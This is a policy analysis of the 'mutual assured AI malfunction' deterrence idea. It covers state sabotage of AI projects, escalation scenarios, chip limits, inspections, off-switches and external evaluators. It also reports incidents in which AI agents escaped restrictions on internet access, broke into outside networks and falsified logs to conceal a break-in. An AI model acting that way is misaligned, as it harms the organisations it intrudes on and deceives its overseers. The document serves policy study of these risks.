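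The United States is better equipped for sabotage than any other state, and its attacks on Iran's nuclear sites show that it is willing to use force against a technology it fears. But it is ahead in AI, so for now it has less reason to sabotage anyone. Its threat would matter most if a Chinese company were about to overtake the American ones, or if an American company already had superintelligence and the US government wanted to stop anyone else from building it.

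Russia may have more reason than China to carry out an attack, because it can't hope to catch up and has little AI of its own to lose to retaliation. Mueller and his coauthors compare this exchange to giving up a rook to take an opponent's queen. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something other than Russian AI, and Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons discourage that. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their models.

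Weaker powers can credibly threaten only some kinds of sabotage. North Korea has capable hackers, almost no AI industry and a nuclear arsenal that protects it from invasion, so its threat of cyber sabotage would be believable. But it probably couldn't keep up a long campaign against a well-defended company. Iran has shown that it will bomb data centers near its borders, but it can't easily reach those in the United States. American allies such as Britain and France would have the skill to sabotage an American project, but they depend on the United States for their security and would more likely complain in private.

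No government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage a company because its research was approaching superintelligence. Iran's threats against data centers in 2026 concerned military contracts and the war. Russian and Chinese leaders have objected to an AI monopoly without threatening to prevent one by force. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he called a monopoly undesirable and offered to share Russia's technology. In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organization for AI cooperation.

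China may not yet consider AGI important enough to threaten sabotage over it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Either government could use such a channel to make a threat that outsiders would not know about.

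American analysts have been more open about the possibility than their government. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project. In a South China Morning Post article quoted by the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, Jacob Stokes, a CNAS researcher and former White House official, said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. The article said these could include strikes on Chinese data centers. His recommendation suggests that, as far as he knew, such planning was not far advanced.

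When leading companies interrupted their training in 2026, they gave reasons unrelated to foreign threats. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had slipped past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks to improve alignment and security. A foreign government that had privately threatened either company could not have told from these announcements whether its threat had any effect.

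## Would threats and sabotage escalate?

A government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project has to guess how likely the attack is to start a war, without a close precedent to go by. Even a threat could make a company hurry or hide its work, which would alarm its rivals further. If a rival did attack, the host state might hit back. It might also retaliate against the wrong country, or for sabotage that never happened.

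### Haste and secrecy

About a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM could make the rivalry between AI powers less stable, mainly because nobody could tell when a rival's AI was about to become dangerous. In the central passage, which Mazarr quotes in his later essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they wrote that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw, and that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

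The poor observability that worries Arnold could also lead to escalation, because a state may attack on suspicion, and an innocent rival that expects this has reason to hide its work or strike first.

Mazarr adds that the threat rewards speed. A company that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to prevent the attack. Suppose a careful project would take 12 months, a reckless one would take 8, and a rival needs 10 months to detect the project and prepare to sabotage it. The threat would give a company that could otherwise be careful a reason to be reckless, because only the 8-month project would finish before the rival was ready. This problem would be smaller if the rival threatened only fully automated research and the company believed that slower methods were safe from attack.

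### From a failed training run to open conflict

Large training runs often break down for ordinary reasons. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers usually fix the fault and carry on. The following scenario begins with a failure that engineers can't explain, at an American company that China has warned against automating its research.

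1. **The run fails.** After six weeks the model's performance collapses, and nobody can find the bug. If an earlier saved copy works, the engineers return to it and the matter probably ends there.
2. **Investigators find an intruder.** Chinese spies have been reading the company's messages for months but have changed nothing. The investigators connect the spying with the failure. With more time, they might find that the spies never had access to the training system.
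3. **The company blames China.** Its executives would rather tell investors about a foreign attack than about their own mistake. American officials could have independent engineers check the evidence before accepting this account.
4. **The United States retaliates.** It disrupts a Chinese AI company's data center and considers this proportionate. It could have asked China for an explanation first, but a guilty government would also deny the attack. To prove its innocence, China might have to reveal how it had been spying.
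5. **China hits back.** Chinese leaders know they sabotaged nothing, so they suspect that the United States invented a pretext for holding back Chinese AI. They could accept the loss and protest. Instead they cut the power to several American data centers, the outage spreads to a hospital, and patients die.
6. **The armed forces prepare to fight.** Each side puts its forces near Taiwan on alert and takes the other's alert for preparation to attack. A call between the two leaders may be the last good chance to stop.

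Most incidents would end early. Suppose an unexplained failure leads to war only if four things happen in turn: American officials accept the company's account, the United States retaliates, China retaliates in response, and one side then uses military force. If each step has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, fewer than 1% of such failures would lead to war. But with 20 independent failures, the chance of at least one war would be about 15%.

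A standing threat of sabotage makes the third step more likely. Officials who had never heard of such a threat would probably suspect a bug. Covert sabotage works partly by looking like an accident, so officials who expect it are more likely to suspect sabotage when a real accident happens.

Government officials have suspected the wrong attacker before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but American and British officials later blamed Russia.

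Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make it even harder to identify who is behind an act of sabotage. An AI system could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication, and a swarm of AI agents might have no identifiable operator. AI can also help investigators, but they would have to consider whether the company's own model caused the failure, since OpenAI's own agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026.

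The "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran four times in 2025, showed how much depends on identifying the attacker correctly. Participants, who included current and former government officials, first heard that a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would quickly need China's help to stop the AI from spreading, and it could hardly seek that help while moving against China. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses.

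A week later in the game, participants learned that rogue AI agents had carried out the attack. A president who had already moved against China would by then have antagonized the country whose help he most needed. Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. Starting with these could give a government time to investigate.

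### Cyberattacks have rarely led to war

So far, states have seldom answered a cyberattack with military force. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire. States have sometimes used hacking to avoid fighting. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

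Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, explain why restraint is common. Because hacking is secret and deniable, the victim's leaders have some time to calm down before the public demands a response. Access to an enemy's network is also valuable for spying, and a government may lose that access if it uses it to break something. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military strategy, adds that cyberattacks usually destroy less than bombs do, which makes them easier to tolerate. The limited damage also makes them easier to launch, so there may be a great deal of sabotage even if victims retaliate with restraint.

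Experiments have mostly found the same thing. In a survey experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects.

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that survey respondents with a wide range of responses to choose from used cyber options to calm a military crisis more often than not. But The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose to limit escalation only about 43% of the time. The result seemed to depend on what kind of political system the countries had.

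The same article describes "Netwar," a wargame set in a weak, corrupt state, in which players represented the government, a paramilitary group, a multinational company or a network of hackers and activists. The results were more mixed than in games between states. Players running the government tended to hack its domestic opponents, who blackmailed the government by leaking its secrets. Disputes involving private groups may not follow the pattern of cyber conflict between governments.

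Public support for retaliation also depends on whether an attack kills people. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das tested how Americans' support changed with the consequences of a cyberattack and the evidence about who did it. Cyberattacks that killed Americans produced much more support for air strikes than attacks that only did economic damage. Bipartisan agreement about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it increased support for a wider range of responses. An attack that ruined a training run might therefore provoke much less demand for war than one that cut off a hospital.

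These studies have limits. Survey respondents may not decide as presidents would, and what Americans say about retaliation is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. People may also act differently when they have to play out a crisis. One study tested the effect of low-yield nuclear weapons in both a survey and a wargame. The weapons seemed to encourage escalation in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

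### When a government fears for its survival

The historical record may look peaceful partly because attackers chose targets that weren't worth a war. States have stolen secrets, erased office computers and disrupted elections, but nobody has used a cyberattack to take away what a nuclear power considered its best hope of safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between skilled hacking powers, few cyberattacks have done severe damage. Research on mild attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a state would react to losing its leading AI project.

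*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study a crisis with much higher stakes. Teams acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed country. Some learned that they had a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems might be vulnerable. Confidence in their own hacking encouraged some teams to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, but fear of being vulnerable did not drive teams to use nuclear weapons first. Vulnerable teams were, however, more inclined to automate nuclear launches or let lower commanders order them.

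The finding about fear is encouraging, although the players knew that nobody would die. The finding about confidence is more worrying for MAIM. A government confident that it could quietly disable a data center might attack sooner than one that doubted its hackers, and it might badly misjudge what would happen next.

Lonergan and Lonergan's reassuring conclusion also has an exception for cyberattacks that affect nuclear command and communications. A rival's cyberattack on a frontier AI company could come close to this exception if the armed forces used the company's models to analyze warnings of attack. The rival might only want to delay the company's research, but officers who lost their warning software would have to consider whether missiles were coming.

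In another game, *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and AI companies in a race to build more powerful systems. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. A game about an AI race encourages players to think AI will matter a great deal, so the players' behavior is better evidence of what people might do if they believed that than of how likely they are to believe it.

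Mazarr doubts that leaders will face such a stark choice. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still have to be tested and weapons manufactured. If so, no single advance would threaten a rival with subjugation. Neither American nor Chinese officials currently seem to expect such an advance.

If he is right, the research on ordinary cyber conflict is a fairly good guide, but China would also have little reason to attack. This creates a trade-off for MAIM, because leaders would carry out the threat only if they believed their survival was at stake, and that belief makes restraint after an attack less likely.

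Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target could deter the sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure, which many readers took to include cyberattacks. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make them more reluctant to attack by promising massive retaliation, but the promise would be dangerous if China took it for a bluff. China would then attack, expecting a limited response, and the American president would have to choose between escalating and breaking a public promise.

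A cyberattack that ruined a training run and hurt nobody would probably not start a war by itself. War seems more likely if the attack kills people or disrupts military systems, or if it fails and the attacker turns to missiles.

### Protecting a project can help or hurt

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave AI projects vulnerable to attack, because a rival that saw a project moving beyond its reach might attack while it still could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly warn that once hacking and other forms of sabotage became too hard, a rival would have only missiles left, with no milder step to take first.

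In one example, a state starts hiding its frontier work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced system yet. The rival fires missiles at the data center and risks a nuclear war.

Mazarr draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He argues that mutual assured destruction worked because neither superpower could gain by attacking first, while MAIM makes attacking first routine. On this view, a project that can survive an attack makes peace more likely, since there is less to gain by attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict.

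The two sides are partly describing different stages. A rival has little reason to attack a project that is already too well protected to destroy, but it has a reason to attack now if the project will reach that point next year. Partial protection may be worst, because it can keep out hackers while leaving the building open to missiles. Even complete protection would not reassure a rival that expected the finished AI to disarm it. A submarine that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate, but an AI project that survives might let its owner win. The Cold War comparison therefore holds only as long as both countries' nuclear forces remain safe from AI.

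### Is the race itself to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They say escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate, but that agreed escalation ladders, continuing talks and inspections would at least give the attacks some order.

This is a good answer to part of the commentary by Rehman and colleagues. Poor intelligence would be dangerous in any race in which governments feared for their survival, and an escalation ladder gives a worried government milder options than launching missiles. But the answer is weaker if governments don't yet fear for their survival, because preparing for sabotage would then add to the danger.

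A ladder also helps limit retaliation, but only if the victim accepts it. American leaders would have to agree in advance, at least tacitly, that China could ruin a training run without provoking a severe response. They might reasonably fear that agreeing to this would invite more cyberattacks. Even if leaders reached an agreement, their subordinates might not keep to it. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and President Kennedy remarked that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word." A hacking unit could similarly continue an operation after its leaders had agreed to stop.

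The reply does much less to prevent retaliation against the wrong country. The claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution may hold before an attack. Afterward, the host state has to decide whom to punish, and an escalation ladder only ranks attacks by severity. A state that wanted to weaken both the United States and China could sabotage an American project and let China take the blame. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party provokes in this way.

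Another critic objected in March 2025 that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning no outcome in which each side does best by continuing as it is. The critic argued that superintelligence, unlike nuclear war, offers a possibly infinite prize, and that sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, is uncertain and may only delay the project. On this view, racing is always better than restraint, and attacking a rival becomes more attractive than cooperating. The critic called this the "Jackpot Jinx."

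Assuming an infinite prize makes the argument too easy, because even a tiny chance of winning it would outweigh any finite punishment, and no threat could deter anyone, however certain or severe. But a larger finite prize can also make a threat fail. In the earlier example of a project worth 100 units, defying the threat was worth 28 on average and safer work was worth 35, so the owner did better to yield. If success were worth 200 instead, defiance would be worth 68 and the threat would fail.

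The objection is also not quite right mathematically. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium, though players may have to choose at random. The better objection is that the equilibrium may be a bad one. In Root's basic model, each country does best by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is stable.

To defend MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja need to show that the race would be more dangerous without it, which so far is unresolved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say they can't determine whether a race or a deterrence regime carries a higher risk of nuclear escalation.

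### When the target is a company

An attack on an AI company would also affect people who have nothing to do with its research. Hospitals, banks and public services may use the same models or rent computers in the same building. Attackers who aim at one network can also lose control of their malware. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The victims' governments publicly blamed Russia and imposed sanctions but did not use force. They might have reacted differently if many people had died.

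Attacking sites in third countries brings more governments into the dispute. Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were attacks on those countries as well as on an American company. A cyberattack on an American company's data center in Norway could involve NATO, which has said since 2014 that a cyberattack might trigger its mutual defense clause. An attacker that chose a foreign site because it seemed less provocative than one in Texas could end up in a dispute with the whole alliance. The host country could also be slower or more eager to react than the United States, and the attacker would have to predict how both governments would respond.

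A host government may not know whether anyone attacked, because the company holds most of the evidence. The company could hide an intrusion to protect its share price, or it could blame foreigners for its own error. It may also have to disclose an attack before investigators have finished. A rule that American regulators adopted in 2023 generally gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they judge it important to investors, although the government can delay disclosure for national security reasons. A company can report an attack without naming a culprit, but reporters and politicians would quickly suggest one.

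Private ownership of the target can also help keep a crisis from escalating. The United States treated North Korea's attack on Sony as a serious crime and imposed sanctions, but it did not respond as if North Korea had attacked an army base. A president who wanted to avoid war could likewise describe the sabotage of a training run as a crime against a company. This would be harder if the president had already called the company vital to national survival, or if the company ran software for the armed forces.

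But the sabotaged company might respond by itself. After hackers in China broke into its systems in 2009, Google announced the attack in January 2010 and stopped censoring its Chinese search results two months later. Its engineers also reportedly got into a computer in Taiwan that the hackers had used, to trace them. A company with a frontier model might have more at stake than Google did, and could search a foreign network for weaknesses much faster. It might be tempted to disable the computers it believed were attacking it.

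American law generally forbids such private counterattacks, and most companies would leave retaliation to the government. The law is less likely to prevent a counterattack if an employee gives an AI system broad orders to defend the network and the system interprets them to include attacking other networks. China would see that the attack came from an American company's computers and could reasonably suspect that Washington had ordered it. American officials might first hear about the counterattack from the Chinese government, which would have trouble telling their denial from a cover story.

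## What could make such deterrence safer, or replace it?

Most proposals for improving on MAIM would give a government that fears a rival's AI project an alternative to attacking it. Some would keep the threat but make it more workable, by setting the red line at something outsiders can observe or by letting rivals check and halt each other's projects without cyberattacks or missile strikes. Others would drop the threat and prepare each country to withstand a rival's lead. Nearly all of them need the AI companies' cooperation, and by December 2026 the companies had agreed to only a small part of what the proposals require.

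### Drawing the line at chips

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis prefers an earlier red line, on chip production or on the number of chips gathered in data centers. This would keep the threat of sabotage but give rivals more time. Chip factories and large data centers take years to build, so a rival could notice a violation before it was too late to respond. Abecassis acknowledges that such a line would prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of restricting only its last stage, and would delay some of the benefits.

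An AI company would have to register its chips, let someone count them and stay under a ceiling, which it could not evade by redefining "supervision." If the limit applied to chip production, most of the burden would fall on suppliers such as TSMC and ASML, and the AI company would have fewer chips to buy.

The ceiling on chips would have to fall as algorithms improved. Suppose the computing needed for a recursion halves every year. A ceiling of 100,000 chips that rules out a recursion today would have to drop to 12,500 in three years to be equally strict, and companies would have to give up chips they had bought legally. Companies have also kept building data centers since Abecassis wrote in April 2025. Some may already be over any ceiling that would have been useful, and forcing them back under it would be compellence rather than deterrence.

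Abecassis recommends studying inducements, such as a promised share of AI's benefits, alongside the threats. This might answer the complaint that a state loses its AI program even if it obeys. So far, though, governments have limited chips one-sidedly. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions did not limit American companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. They would be more likely to accept a limit that visibly bound American companies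 too.

### Inspections that protect secrets

Inspections could make a later red line workable, if states could agree to them without first having to threaten each other. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for foreign inspectors at a private American company. Soviet inspectors watched the gates of the company's rocket plant in Utah for 13 years, while Americans watched a Soviet plant. Both sides were looking for anything large enough to hold a banned missile. An AI model fits on a hard drive, so inspectors at an AI company would have to examine the chips instead.

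In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might detect forbidden AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the company would keep records of how it had trained its models. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the records. If a company secretly used 2% of its chips for forbidden training, an inspector who checked 100 random chips would have an 87% chance of picking at least one of those chips. The calculation assumes that the inspector's list of chips is complete, but chips in a secret data center would be missing from it.

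In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed ways to verify compliance with AI agreements. They concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, which would rely on security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for instance through whistleblower programs. Many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

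These methods suit a limit on training better than a ban on intelligence recursion. To tell whether people still supervise the research, inspectors would need logs of what each AI agent did and which employee approved it. They might still disagree about what the logs meant, as METR's researchers found at Anthropic despite unusually good access.

A company under inspection would have to open its sites, keep the logs and protect employees who reported violations. It would also have to trust the inspectors' equipment. A device attached to every chip would be a good place to hide a spying tool or a means of sabotaging the whole project. In 1999, American officials told reporters that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. The host government's security services might refuse the inspections for this reason, even if the company was willing.

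### A joint off-switch

A joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, would let governments stop a project as well as check it. One design uses chips that run only with a valid permit, which the governments renew every week or so. If a project looked dangerous, a government could withhold the permit and the chips would stop. Nobody would have to guess who had stopped the chips, so retaliation against the wrong country would be much less likely than with covert sabotage.

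If both governments have to agree to use the switch, it cannot stop a project that the host wants to continue. If either can act alone, China could turn off American AI during a dispute over Taiwan. One compromise would be a switch that always halts both countries' large projects together, so that neither government could use it without setting back its own. A country about to be overtaken would still have less to lose from a halt than one about to take the lead.

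The switch would also need to be in nearly all the relevant chips, including Chinese ones. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under license, while it tried to build its own supply. A switch only in American chips would therefore miss much of China's future computing.

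A company would have to buy only chips with the lock and accept that a foreign government could interrupt its business. It would also have to persuade its customers that hackers could not use the switch. The host country would have to ban unlocked chips, because a company with a secret stock of them would gain most when its competitors had to stop.

### Punishing a company after it wins

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), the policy researcher David Manheim proposes that the future AI itself enforce agreements on AI. Governments and companies would still have to negotiate the rules, and they would publicly agree that anyone who broke them should lose more than they gained. If enough people discussed this agreement beforehand, a superintelligence's training data would probably include it. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human values might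 then refuse to reward its makers for breaking the rules, or might punish them.

The proposal addresses a serious weakness of MAIM, which is that nobody may be able to punish the winner once it has superintelligence. It also doesn't depend on spies noticing the violation in time. But the penalty has to be large if enforcement is uncertain. Suppose breaking the agreement would bring a company 100 units, and the company thinks there is a 25% chance that its AI would enforce the agreement. If the AI only took the gain away, the company would still expect to gain 75 units on average. Complying would be the better choice only if the AI would also impose a further loss of more than 300 units.

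Manheim admits that an AI might care only about what its makers want. He replies that building such a system would be self-defeating, because the system would be explicitly untrustworthy, and he hopes most developers would not try. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a company may well think that a perfectly obedient AI is the most trustworthy kind, and a company planning to break an agreement has a particular reason to build one. Developers who want to be able to correct their models' mistakes may also dislike a model that can decide to punish them.

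Under the proposal, a company would at first only have to endorse the agreement and promise not to train its models to disregard it. Checking whether the company had kept its promise would again require inspections, because someone would have to look at the training data and test the models. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at the margin, which seems about right.

### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

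Mazarr would replace MAIM with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple.

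Mazarr does not expect much from promises alone, because the United States and China trust each other too little. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American officials still doubt it. He sees promises as a starting point to which governments can add other measures, including visible restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.

Frelinger and Mueller have a similar aim in their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with the ability to strike back. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it.

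Resilience makes a government less tempted to strike, for two reasons. Attacking a well-protected project achieves less, and a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, where the cyberattack had an expected benefit of 30 units and a downside of 10, both effects would reduce the benefit.

| | Expected benefit of attacking | Cost | Worth doing? |
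|---|---|---|---|
| No added resilience | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Target's defenses halve the effect of the attack | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Attacker's own preparations cut its possible loss by 40% | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 9 | 10 | No |

On these invented figures, neither kind of resilience is enough alone. The third row implies, uncomfortably for Washington, that Americans would be safer if China could withstand an American lead. China's nuclear weapons already help it do so, as Fearon's argument implies.

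An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to reach AGI might keep its advantage almost indefinitely, so each side will rush to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. If that is right, the losing country will never recover. If Mazarr is instead right that AI's advantages will arrive gradually and unevenly, countries will have time to adapt.

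Mazarr's strategy also has some internal tension. He wants to hide and disperse American AI projects while learning as much as possible about Chinese ones. If China did the same, both countries' projects would be better defended, but each country would know less about the other's progress and might think its rival was further ahead than it was.

Companies would find resilience the easiest of these proposals to accept. They would have to improve security, spread their work over more sites, keep backups and perhaps report incidents to the government, but they could do this without limiting training or admitting foreign inspectors. According to a July 2026 RAND paper, managing AI's dangers well could also give a firm a competitive advantage if damaging incidents become more common. But a company could do everything Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller recommend and still begin an intelligence recursion.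 Resilience might limit the damage if the company lost control of its system, without making the loss of control any less likely. It also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In 2024, the United States made its first attempt at detailed talks on AI with China, sending a large delegation to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the danger as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

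In September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The presidents then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for a line the two governments could use to tell each other about AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

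If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese network by mistake, a prompt warning over such a line would make Beijing less likely to suspect that Washington had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant specializing in China, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country would probably trigger a warning. He says each government would first have to make its leading AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold.

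American rules on such reports are still patchy. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long in a crisis. A company may also not know it has anything to report. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

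In November, Bessent said that the U.S. and Chinese governments were still establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could be a modest first step toward verification, although comparing methods is much less intrusive than inspecting a company. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the next round had not yet taken place and that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Public reports do not make clear whether that round took place before the end of November.

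Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It also concerns military use of AI, so it would not restrain a company automating its research. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

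### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

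The accord was still voluntary when officials met the companies on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to announce by then how it would keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

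The controls could make a loss of control less likely, which would remove one reason for a foreign government to attack. But none of the announced milestones limits automated research or gives a foreign government any way to check what a company is doing. The accord leaves enforcement to the companies and their auditors. The US government has much stronger powers over its companies, as the Fable 5 order showed, but has not used them to enforce the accord.

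One signatory, Meta, employs MAIM coauthor Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer, so he now helps run the kind of company MAIM would threaten. VOA reports that on November 22 he published an essay warning that people would struggle to keep control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, and urging AI researchers to leave the "default path." The president was less worried, and at a summit in Shenzhen that month he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would presumably include an agreement allowing foreign inspections.

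### Outside evaluators

The companies have gone further in opening themselves to outsiders they choose. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. More than 100 researchers and others soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators who control what they publish and whose pay does not depend on what they find.

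Embedded evaluators could see dangers that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and that some of the worst losses of control might happen while only the company's staff are using a model. An intelligence recursion would also happen inside the company, perhaps long before any product went on sale.

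By October, Anthropic had begun to keep its promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those on the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

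OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will have access to unfinished models and training data. OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavorable, but Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

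Evaluators like these already do part of the work a treaty inspector would do. METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic covers much of what a rival watching for a recursion would want to know, and its published report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

A Chinese official reading that report would have to trust an American nonprofit about the missing evidence, knowing that Anthropic had chosen the nonprofit and decided what to remove. Evaluators chosen by both governments would be more convincing, but the company and the host government would both have to let them in. American officials worried about a Chinese project have even less evidence. All five executives whom the AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites as supporters of embedded evaluation work for American companies.
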